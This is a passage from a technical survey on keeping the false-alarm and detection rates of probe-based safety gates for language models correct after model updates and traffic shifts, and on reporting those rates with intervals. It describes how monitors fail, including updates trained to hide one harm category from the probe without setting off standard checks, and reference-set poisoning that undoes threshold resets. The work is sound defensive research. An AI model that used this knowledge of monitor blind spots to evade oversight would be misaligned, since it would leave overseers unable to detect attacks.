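Shire and Kim compared several ways to tell whether an update has damaged a gate. They counted a gate as damaged if its FPR at least doubled or at least halved. They used 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from their first phase, of which about 103 were damaged. They measured the damage on test prompts separate from the stored prompts used to set the threshold.

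The AUROC rule raises an alarm if the probe is stale by Duan's criteria, meaning that its AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. A developer could compute the AUROC from stored harmful and harmless prompts, but Shire and Kim computed it on their test prompts. The other checks use only the stored harmless prompts.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares all the scores on harmless inputs before and after the update. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and raises an alarm if a gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

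A third check estimates the FPR from the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, before the update ($\mu_0$, $\sigma_0$) and after it ($\mu_1$, $\sigma_1$). It treats the scores as normally distributed and computes the ratio of the new rate to the old one at the threshold $T$:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)}$$

It raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The direct count uses the same cutoffs but counts how many stored harmless prompts reach the threshold before and after the update.

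| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two of the 156 cases, since most of the updates had barely changed the ranking. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead raised many false alarms, flagging nearly half of the undamaged cases. It responds to any clear change in the scores, including changes that matter little at the threshold. In the worked example with normal scores, an upward shift of about 0.15 is enough for significance at the usual 5% level with 1,000 prompts each before and after. That shift raises the FPR only from 1% to 1.5%, and doubling the FPR would take a shift of 0.27.

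The other two checks did about equally well. The direct count requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but at a target of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 prompts exceed the threshold to begin with. The estimated rate uses all 1,000 scores, so it is less noisy, but it can be wrong if the tail isn't normal. Shire and Kim give no intervals for these percentages, so the small differences don't show which check is better.

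The estimated rate also failed in some cases that the pooled figures don't show. For the Qwen2.5 update, it flagged on average only one of about three damaged layers. For the step from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it raised a false alarm on two of the three undamaged layers.

Shire and Kim also tried average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data. It flagged only 47.9% of the damaged cases at the chosen cutoffs, but it ranked damaged cases above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), so with other cutoffs it might have done as well.

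Comparing activations is a poor substitute for measuring error rates. Centered kernel alignment measures how similar two models' activations are on the same prompts, with a maximum of 1. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the FPR more than tripled.

Duan trained a model to predict each probe's loss of AUROC from information available before anyone tests the update, which could help a developer with many probes decide which to check first. If the developer can recheck only 30% of the probes, the model's ranking finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler rankings do. But because it predicts changes in AUROC, it could give low priority to a probe whose AUROC is unchanged but whose FPR has risen fifteenfold. The direct count needs only one pass of the stored prompts through the new language model, which takes little enough compute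 to do for every probe after every update.

### Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts

If the FPR has moved, the simplest repair is to keep the same probe and reset the threshold using the new scores of the stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for the nine cells of their first phase. The FPR then averaged 0.98 to 1.02 times the target with the old calibration prompts, and 0.96 to 1.02 with fresh harmless prompts from the same source.

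Those figures are averages over many random splits, and a single reset is as noisy as the original calibration. The developer can use a certified threshold here too, as long as the stored prompts are independent draws from the harmless requests that the gate will receive. *The Base Case*, the anonymous submission that followed probes through training stages, reports that a reset on prompts from another population leaves the FPR off target. The developer also has to keep the prompts themselves, because the old scores alone can't be converted into new ones. An attacker who can add prompts to the reference set can undo a reset.

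Resetting the threshold restores the false positive rate but not always the detection rate. After the first Mistral update on Aegis, the reset threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. On WildGuardMix, detection after the reset was 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other seven cells, detection was close to its old level or above it.

The developer can't tell from the harmless scores which of these outcomes has occurred. Suppose an update raises all harmless scores in the worked example by 0.5, so the developer raises the threshold from 2.326 to 2.826. The detection rate then depends on how the update changed the attacks' scores.

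| Change in harmful scores | FPR after reset | Detection after reset |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by 0.5 | 1% | 75% |
| None | 1% | 57% |
| Fall by 0.5 | 1% | 37% |

The harmless scores are identical in all three rows, so any check or repair based on them alone gives the same result in each. After a model update, the developer can measure detection by running stored harmful prompts through the new model and scoring them, which also requires no new labels.

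Monitoring the overall detection rate can still miss a drop in detection for one category of harm. Shire and Kim tested updates that they had trained to hide one category of harmful request from the probe. For one of three categories, detection fell by at least ten percentage points in three of five training runs, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated rate raised an alarm. A separate set of 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category revealed the drop in all three runs. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the results of the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it, so its success is only preliminary evidence.

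### Carrying the threshold over with unlabeled traffic

A developer without stored harmless prompts might use unlabeled traffic. If the old threshold was the 14th-highest score among 1,000 requests, quantile transfer sets the new threshold at the 14th-highest score under the new model. In Shire and Kim's tests, with 1,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, the resulting FPR was 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

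The method assumes that the share of harmful requests stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5% on Aegis, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and detection fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%. If 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the gate flags only about 14, it can't catch more than 28% of the harmful ones. With 250 harmful requests, the limit is under 6%, and the measured detection rates on Aegis were 3.7% to 5.0%. The gate therefore catches a smaller share of attacks as they become more common. Scoring one saved sample of traffic with both models avoids this problem because the share of attacks in the sample can't change.

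Another repair, re-standardising, adjusts the probe's inputs. Shire and Kim's probe subtracts an average from each number in the activation and divides by a standard deviation, both computed on the training prompts. Re-standardising replaces these with averages and standard deviations from the new model's activations. When the new values were computed on the balanced training prompts, the FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. When they were computed on traffic that was 1% harmful, the FPR was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cells.

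Half of the training prompts were harmful, so the original average lies midway between the classes. In the worked example, harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones average 3, so the balanced average is 1.5, while traffic with 1% attacks averages 0.03. Subtracting the traffic average instead of the balanced one raises every score by almost 1.5, which increases the FPR from 1% to about 20%. A purely harmless reference has the same effect. Re-standardising therefore needs a reference with the same balance of classes as the training data, although nobody has to relabel it.

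### Why realignment can restore AUROC and miss the target rate

Realignment tries to undo the update before the probe reads the activations. The developer runs the same unlabeled prompts through both models and looks for a matrix $A$ that turns each new activation $h'(x)$ back into the old one $h(x)$:

$$\min_A \sum_x \lVert A\,h'(x) - h(x) \rVert^2$$

The old probe then scores $A\,h'(x)$. Duan tested this on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer, of which 111 needed repair, and counted every repair as successful. For the personal-information probes, which had degraded most, realignment brought the median AUROC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Deliberately mismatching the prompts made the probes much worse, so the benefit depended on pairing the activations correctly.

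Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. Neither condition involves a threshold. If realignment leaves all scores slightly too high or too close together, the ranking can be perfect while the FPR is well off target.

Shire and Kim also measured the FPR. They realigned probes with two kinds of matrix, one fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large entries, and one fitted by the Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections. They tested both on nine first-phase cells, nine second-phase updates and nine LoRA fine-tunes. None of the original probes was stale, so there was no ranking failure to repair, and none of the realigned probes was stale either. The FPR was more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with the Procrustes method.

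Ridge realignment even damaged gates that had been working. Without any repair, only three of the nine second-phase updates changed the FPR by more than a factor of 1.5, but after ridge realignment all nine did.

Part of the reason may be that a regression's predictions usually vary less than the values they predict. If realignment reduced the standard deviation of the harmless scores in the worked example from 1 to 0.9, the FPR would fall from 1% to 0.5%. AUROC would stay the same if the harmful scores moved towards the same point by the same proportion. Shire and Kim predicted how much each kind of matrix would shrink the scores, but the prediction failed in an early run, so shrinkage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

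The two sets of results are compatible, and they suggest using realignment only when an update has damaged the ranking. The developer would then still have to reset the threshold using the realigned scores of harmless prompts, preferably ones not used to fit the matrix.

### Noticing a change in live traffic

The share of requests that the gate flags is the easiest number to watch when the users change but the model doesn't. Attacks are usually rare, so this share is close to the FPR. In the million-request example, the gate flags 10,079 requests. If it flagged only 2,000, the FPR could be at most about 0.2%, and the developer would know without labels that the gate was flagging a smaller share of harmless requests than before.

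A rise in flags is harder to interpret. If the number of flags doubled, the FPR might have risen to 2%, or the number of attacks might have risen from 100 to about 12,900. Reading a few dozen flagged requests would show which had happened, because fewer than one in 200 would be harmful in the first case and about half would be in the second.

No formula based on the scores alone can always make this distinction. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim cite, studies probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. It shows that no correction computed only from unlabeled scores can give calibrated probabilities after every possible update. This is because the same set of scores can come from different mixtures of right and wrong answers, or of harmless and harmful requests, and each mixture would need a different correction.

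Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, show how badly such corrections can go wrong. They tested seven on a detector of faked speech, which reads audio rather than a language model's activations. They set the detector's threshold on one benchmark, then applied it to In-the-Wild, where 37% of the speech is fake, and to a sample of ASVspoof 2021, where 96% is fake. The last two columns of the table give the average of the two error rates for three of the options.

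| Correction | Genuine speech rejected, In-the-Wild | Average error, In-the-Wild | Average error, ASVspoof 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 39.5% | 17.1% |
| Guessed labels | 47.3% | 24.4% | 50.0% |
| Matching the covariance of internal features | 87.2% | 43.7% | 15.5% |

The second method treats the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then fits a new scale and threshold to these guesses. It helped most on In-the-Wild. On ASVspoof 2021, both quarters were mostly fakes, and the corrected detector accepted every recording. None of the seven corrections was reliable on both collections. Standardising the scores made the detector reject 89.9% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild, because the average it used came from a mixture of genuine and fake recordings.

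Guessing that the highest-scoring quarter of requests are attacks would not work for a safety gate. If a million requests include 100 attacks, that quarter contains 250,000 requests, and at least 249,900 of them are harmless.

### Corrections that assume a particular kind of shift

Some methods avoid guessing labels by assuming that only one thing has changed. Importance weighting assumes a covariate shift, a change only in the mix of requests. It gives every calibration prompt $x$ a weight

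$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common that kind of prompt has become among harmless requests. Developers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. The estimated FPR is then the total weight of the flagged calibration prompts divided by the total weight of all of them.

Suppose 1,000 harmless calibration prompts include 980 ordinary chat prompts and 20 security questions, and the gate flags six of the chat prompts and four of the security questions, an FPR of 1%. If security questions grow to 20% of harmless traffic, each one gets a weight of 10 and each chat prompt a weight of 0.82, and the weighted FPR is 4.5%. Most of that estimate comes from the four flagged security questions. With only 20 security questions in the sample, their true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

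Importance weighting fails altogether if the calibration set has no security questions, because no weight can make up for missing examples. It can also mislead when attacks become more common. The traffic is unlabeled, so the classifier may give extra weight to harmless prompts that resemble the new attacks.

Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to guarantee the average FPR, again under a covariate shift. For a new request with weight $w_{\text{new}}$, it uses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

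$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i > t} w_i + w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \le \alpha$$

where the sums run over the harmless calibration prompts. With equal weights, this is the conformal rule for setting a threshold. Counting the new request's own weight as a false alarm makes the threshold depend on the kind of request.

In the example, the calibration weights add up to 1,000, so a security question with a weight of 10 contributes 10 out of 1,010, or 0.99%. That uses nearly all of the 1% target, so the gate can flag the question only if it scores above every calibration prompt. At a weight of 11, the gate could never flag it. The method keeps its guarantee by giving up detection on the kinds of request that have become much more common, which may include the ones attackers imitate. The guarantee also assumes exact weights, so it is only approximate when the weights are estimated.

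Label-shift correction makes the opposite assumption, that only the base rate has changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola describe a version of it in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). If the gate flags a share $a$ of requests, and its error rates are the same as before, the new base rate is

$$\pi' = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The threshold needs no correction under this assumption, but the estimate is useful for recalculating precision or adjusting the probe's probabilities. When attacks are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to changes in the FPR. If the gate's FPR in the million-request example rose from 1% to 1.1%, the formula would count the extra flags as evidence of more attacks, and the estimated base rate would be about 14 times too high.

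Adaptive conformal inference assumes nothing about how the requests change, but it needs feedback. After each harmless request, it updates the share $a_t$ of calibration scores that should lie above the threshold:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the request caused a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. A false alarm makes the gate less likely to flag later requests, and each harmless request that passes makes it slightly more likely to flag them. The gate flags nothing while $a_t$ is zero or below.

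Adding up the steps gives a limit on false alarms over the long run. With a target of 1%, a starting value of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.005$, the total number of false alarms never exceeds 1% of the harmless requests by more than three, however the traffic changes. But three false alarms close together push $a_t$ below zero, and the gate then flags nothing for nearly 100 harmless requests. A smaller $\gamma$ makes such gaps less likely but slows the response to a real change.

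The feedback is also hard to get in practice, because someone has to review each flagged request, ideally before the gate processes the next one. Requests that pass need no review if the developer treats them all as harmless, which is nearly right when attacks are rare. If reviewers mistake attacks for harmless requests, the gate will raise its threshold and let more attacks through. Even with perfect feedback, the method controls only the FPR, so if harmless requests start to resemble attacks, it will raise the threshold and detect fewer attacks.

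### What a small labeled sample adds

New labels are the most direct way to correct for an input shift, and sometimes a few are enough. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of a video-language model to predict whether the model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe was then applied unchanged to 42 videos from another benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the new benchmark, so most of its ranking ability carried over.

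The threshold did not transfer. At the old setting, the probe classified the model as having seen enough in 99.3% of cases, and only 13.8% of its classifications were correct. When Ben-Ami and colleagues refitted only the threshold, using eight labeled videos, accuracy rose to 86.5%, close to the 86.8% achieved with the best possible threshold.

That is good evidence that the old threshold was wrong, but weak evidence that the corrected probe is useful. In most cases the model had not seen enough, and even the best threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than giving the same verdict every time. The benchmark also averages 93 test cases per video, so eight videos may contain about 750 labeled cases.

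A small sample can also make the threshold worse. Moving the threshold with labeled examples raised the F1 score on most of the datasets that Luo and colleagues tested, but lowered it on Chinese translations, from 0.731 to 0.719.

The developer has to test a correction on examples that were not used to choose it. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compares several ways to adapt a threshold to a new set of images, but it fits and tests the corrections on the same harmless examples. The paper acknowledges that this makes the results only descriptive.

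Labels for missed attacks are harder to collect in bulk than labels for harmless requests. The gate in the million-request example misses 20 attacks among 989,921 unflagged requests, so someone reading unflagged requests at random would need to label about 50,000 on average to find one. Starting with requests just below the threshold should turn up narrowly missed attacks sooner, but it won't find attacks that the probe scores like ordinary chat. The developer can also have testers write new attacks and measure what fraction the gate catches, but that rate covers only attacks the testers thought of.

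## Reporting error rates with their uncertainty

An FNR of 5% could come from one miss in 20 test attacks or 50 misses in 1,000. The table adds a 95% interval to each result.

| Misses | Attacks tested | FNR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

A test with 20 attacks can't rule out that the gate misses a quarter of them.

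A single accuracy figure is even less informative, because it combines false alarms and misses. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 language models as content moderators on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, at 82.7% and 84.7%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 25%.

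### Intervals for a single rate

The intervals in the table are Clopper–Pearson intervals. For five misses in 100, the upper limit is 11.3% because a gate with that FNR would miss five or fewer of 100 attacks only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 1.6% because a gate with that FNR would miss five or more only 2.5% of the time. For $k$ errors in $n$ cases, both limits are quantiles of beta distributions:

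$$\text{lower} = \text{Beta}^{-1}_{k,\,n-k+1}(0.025) \qquad \text{upper} = \text{Beta}^{-1}_{k+1,\,n-k}(0.975)$$

The lower limit is 0 when there are no errors, and the upper limit is 1 when every result is an error. At least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, but this guarantee often makes them slightly wider than necessary.

The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually a little narrower:

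$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The middle of the interval is the rate the developer would have measured with about two more errors and two more correct results. For five misses in 100, the 95% interval is 2.2% to 11.2%.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors of this kind for language model evaluations in general. For five misses in 100, the formula gives an interval of 0.7% to 9.3%, which is too low at both ends. For no misses, it gives an interval of zero width.

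*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that when the true detection rate was 95% and the sample had ten cases, the interval contained the true rate only 40% of the time. A sample that small has no misses 60% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single value of 100%, which excludes the true rate.

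Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the normal approximation to compute confidence intervals from fewer than a few hundred cases. For a safety gate, the approximation's accuracy depends more on the number of errors than on the number of cases. If the true false positive rate (FPR) is 0.1% and the developer tests 3,000 harmless prompts, they should expect three false alarms, and the approximation's nominal 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 80% of the time.

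Recommendations for replacing it differ slightly. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) scored intervals on their width and on how far they missed the true value, and Wilson and Jeffreys did best on simulated yes-or-no results. (Jeffreys is a Bayesian interval that starts from half an error and half a correct result.) Anglin considers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson both reasonable, but found one small-sample case in which Wilson's coverage fell to 89%. Clopper–Pearson is therefore safer for guaranteeing that an error rate stays below a limit, and its extra width is a small drawback.

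When a test finds no errors in $n$ cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the error rate at 95% confidence. It comes from solving $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ for the true rate $q$, the same calculation that gave the smallest calibration set for a certified threshold. If a detector raises no false alarms in 300 harmless cases, its FPR could still be as high as about 1%. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 1.2%, because that method splits its 5% error probability equally between an upper and a lower limit.

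Bootstrapping doesn't help when the test results contain no errors. A bootstrap draws new samples from those results, with replacement, and measures how much the error rate varies between them. The new samples contain no errors either, so the interval can collapse to exactly zero, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out.

A developer can also use these formulas to plan a test. According to Anglin, measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points takes 145 harmful cases, and halving that margin takes 562. Harmless cases don't count towards either number.

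### Test cases that resemble each other

All these intervals assume independent cases, but developers often build test sets by rewording a smaller number of prompts. If the gate misses one version of an attack, it will probably miss others. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the versions of a prompt are no more alike in their results than unrelated prompts, and 1 if the gate always treats all versions of a prompt the same way. With $B$ versions of each prompt, $n$ cases carry as much information as

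$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(B-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If a test set has 100 prompts in ten versions each and the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and the 1,000 cases count as about 182. For 50 misses in 1,000, the Wilson interval widens from 3.8%–6.5% to 2.7%–9.2%. Writing 100 versions of each prompt instead of ten would raise the effective number only to 198, so the developer should spend the effort on new prompts.

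In Anglin's simulations, between 5 and 50 people each contributed about 30 texts, the true rate was 90%, and the correlation between texts from the same person was about 0.1. The 95% intervals that treated all texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size and correcting for the small number of people raised coverage to about 95%.

Real correlations vary so much that the developer has to measure them. Miller calculated standard errors for MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 and an effective sample size of roughly 700 instead of 2,500. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the factor was 3.05. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

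Miller's clustered standard error doesn't require a separate estimate of $\rho$. Apart from a negligible correction, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $\bar s$ is the error rate, and $c$ runs over the groups. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so errors that occur together increase the result.

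The cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups. With 100 prompts in ten versions each, the developer draws 100 prompts with replacement, keeps all ten versions of each, and calculates the error rate. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For models that attempt each problem several times, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses a two-level version that also redraws the attempts within each chosen problem. The two-level version suits a test like AgentDojo, where Gao ran each case ten times. Pooling all the attempts into one Wilson interval would treat them as independent.

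Resampling whole groups is unreliable when there are few of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a larger collection. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary intervals contained the true score in 51% of the ten-template draws, and cluster bootstrap intervals contained it in 85%. With 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, cluster bootstrap intervals never contained the true score, because every resample consists of the same repository.

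Qiu got much better coverage on the mathematics problems, between 93% and 98%, by estimating the correlation from other questions and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. A developer could do the same with a correlation from earlier tests of the gate, if those tests are similar. The correlation was 0.74 for Qiu's templates but only about 0.04 for the code repositories.

Attack collections can be even less varied. MTK, the detector that compares prompts with stored examples, caught 0.2% of one attack family on Llama-3. All 500 prompts in that family contain the same underlying request with different suffixes, so they may amount to little more than one case as evidence about other requests, and they couldn't establish that the finding generalises. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 prompts that use the same kind of attack, each with a different request. MTK caught 0.7% of them,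 so the finding held across requests.

When a developer compares two gates on the same prompts, a positive correlation between their errors makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an old gate misses 200 of 1,000 attacks and a new one misses 230. If the results are treated as separate samples, the interval for the 3-point difference runs from −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points. If the gates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, Miller's formula for paired results narrows the interval to 1.4 to 4.6, which is good evidence that the new gate is worse. Reporting only a separate interval for each gate loses this information.

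### Calibration, training and labels

The sample used to set the threshold adds noise to both error rates, on top of the noise from the test sample. In the worked example with normal scores, when the threshold is set on 1,000 harmless prompts, the FPR ranges from 0.5% to 1.7%, and the corresponding FNR falls from about 34% to 19%.

Whether the interval should include this noise depends on what the reported error rates describe. If they describe one particular threshold that the developer will use, the usual interval is enough, because the test measures that threshold's error rates. If they describe a method that other developers will calibrate for themselves, the interval should also reflect the noise in the threshold. The developer can estimate this wider interval by repeating four steps many times: resampling the calibration set, setting a new threshold, resampling the test set, and recording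 both error rates.

The same distinction applies to the random seed used in training. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK on Mistral with 50 seeds. Its detection rate for the family with the single request ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30%, while the published seed gave 100%. The seed also changes which test prompts MTK draws, but the range stayed the same when they redrew only the stored examples. The published seed had the highest average AUROC of all the seeds they ran for three of the four language models, and the second highest for the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds. Judging how well the method works requires the whole range, but a company that deploys one trained detector needs a fresh test of that detector. The error bars on the Gemini probes cover only training runs, so they are useful only for judging the method.

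Wrong labels cause a bias that more data can't reduce. If 1% of the "harmless" prompts in a test set were really attacks, a gate with a true FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 80% would have a measured FPR of about 1.8%, because it would correctly flag most of the hidden attacks. Rereading the flagged prompts would correct most of this error. But if the developer then moved the attacks found this way to the harmful set, the measured detection rate would be too high, because the hidden attacks that the gate missed would still be labeled "harmless".

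Hu checked the labels by having two language models from different companies relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. The models' agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.87. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, this means each model disagreed with about 6% of the labels. With that many labels in doubt, the dataset can still be used to compare moderators with error rates of 10% or more, but not to measure an FPR of 1%.

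The definition of harm can matter more than labeling mistakes. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 answers that an automated judge had classified as harmful, and only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts detected, whether or not the attacks would have produced anything dangerous.

### Why intervals don't cover distribution shift

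An interval describes how much a result would vary between samples from the same source. If a linear probe's FPR were 5% on 100,000 prompts like those in Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions, the interval would run from 4.9% to 5.1%. The probe on Llama-2, with its threshold set for a 5% FPR on Dolly, flagged 19.8% of real users' messages in ToxicChat. Testing more Dolly prompts would narrow the interval for Dolly without providing any information about ToxicChat.

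The simplest remedy is to report a separate row for each distribution, as Kramár and colleagues do for the Gemini probes, but each row needs enough cases. On Llama-2, MTK caught 14 of 19 prompts from one attack family, a detection rate of 74% with a Wilson interval from 51% to 88%. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports the same difficulty with languages. Attempts to certify a separate confidence threshold for each of 51 languages all failed. The strictest threshold required 45 error-free items, and no language had more than 26 items at that level.

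Developers can also report the worst row, which shows high error rates in individual groups that an average would hide. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true error rate. If a gate had an FNR of 20% on each of 12 attack families and the developer tested 50 independent prompts from each, the highest measured FNR would average about 29%. To get limits that hold for all 12 rows at once, the developer can calculate each interval at a confidence level of 99.6% instead of 95%, which divides the allowed 5% error equally among the rows. These limits don't apply to attack families missing from the test.

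A prediction interval estimates how the gate would do on a new distribution. It treats the tested datasets as a sample from a larger population of datasets. The developer converts each rate to log-odds, $y = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and calculates

$$\bar y \pm t_{k-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of datasets, $\bar y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $y$ values, and $t_{k-1}$ is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution. Converting the limits back gives rates between 0 and 1.

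MTK's detection rates on Llama-2 for the 12 attack families range from 3.4% to 96.3%. Given these rates, the formula predicts a detection rate between 2% and 99% for the next family, so the 57% average over the families gives almost no indication of how MTK would do on a new attack. A simpler calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the next family were exchangeable with these 12, it would have a one in 13 chance of being harder to detect than all of them.

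Both calculations are probably optimistic. Three of the 12 families are variants of one method, so there are fewer than 12 independent examples, and attackers look for methods that get past the gate instead of picking them at random. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their own bootstrap intervals measure uncertainty within known attack families and don't cover unseen ones. The separate rows are therefore the most useful of the three remedies, because someone can check the claim in each one. The prediction interval is mainly useful for discouraging readers from relying on the average.

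It is better to report error rates with intervals even when the inputs are likely to change, although a range marked "95%" can look like a guarantee. Gao's AgentDojo threshold, for example, had an upper bound of 8.9% and a realised FPR of 18.7%. Leaving out the interval would hide the sampling error without removing the shift. Developers can make the interval's limits clearer by naming the population in the same sentence and printing a result from a different population next to it.

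People who approve a release can use a single number, but the right one depends on the decision. To plan how many reviewers to hire, a company needs the overall share of requests that the gate will flag. To decide whether security researchers can use the product, it needs the upper limit of the FPR for their questions. Choosing between gates by measured FPR alone can favor the one with the weakest evidence. A gate with 2 false alarms in 200 cases has a lower measured FPR than one with 120 in 10,000 (1.0% versus 1.2%), but its upper limit is higher (3.6% versus 1.4%).

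### Auditing live traffic

In the million-request example, where the FNR is 20%, the developer can find the 80 flagged attacks by reading every alarm, but doesn't know about the 20 missed attacks among the 989,921 requests that passed.

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged requests, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of all unflagged requests, or about 297, could still be harmful. The FNR could therefore be as high as 297 out of 377, or 79%. With only 20 missed attacks in the whole pool, an audit of this size has an 82% chance of finding none.

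To bring the upper limit down to 50%, the developer would need a clean audit of about 37,000 requests. The chance of a clean result would be less than even because of the 20 missed attacks. An audit like this can detect a gate that misses thousands of attacks, but it can't show that the FNR is low when attacks are rare.

Sampling by score should find narrow misses sooner, and it still allows an estimate of the total. The developer gives each unflagged request $i$ a known probability $\pi_i$ of being read, with higher probabilities for higher scores. The estimated number of missed attacks is

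$$\hat M = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{read}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if request $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the probability corrects for the uneven sampling. A harmful request that had a 50% chance of being read counts as two, one for itself and one for a similar request that nobody read.

For example, 15 of the 20 missed attacks are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests, and the other five are scattered among the remaining 979,921. Reviewers read 5,000 requests from each part and find eight attacks in the high-scoring part and none in the rest. This gives an estimated 16 missed attacks and an estimated FNR of 17%. The developer also learns that lowering the threshold to flag the high-scoring part would roughly double the alarms and catch about 16 more attacks.

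However, the upper limit on the FNR is worse. Finding no attacks in 5,000 low-scoring requests is still consistent with up to 0.06% of that part being harmful, or about 588 requests. Adding the estimated 16 puts the limit near 88%, compared with 79% for the random audit. The estimate is also unstable. If the reviewers had found one attack in the low-scoring part, it would have counted as 196, and the estimated FNR would have been 73%.

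Score-based audits are useful for choosing a threshold but provide weak evidence about attacks that the probe scores low. A second detector that doesn't use the probe's scores, such as a language model that reads the text, could select more requests for review. Attacks that both detectors miss would remain as hard to find as before, so the audit should always include a random sample of low-scoring requests.

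### A specimen report

The following report is for an invented gate. Gao recommends defining what a monitor's results mean before testing it, including what it should detect, when it reads the activations, what counts as one case and the consequences of an alarm. The first table gives most of these definitions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
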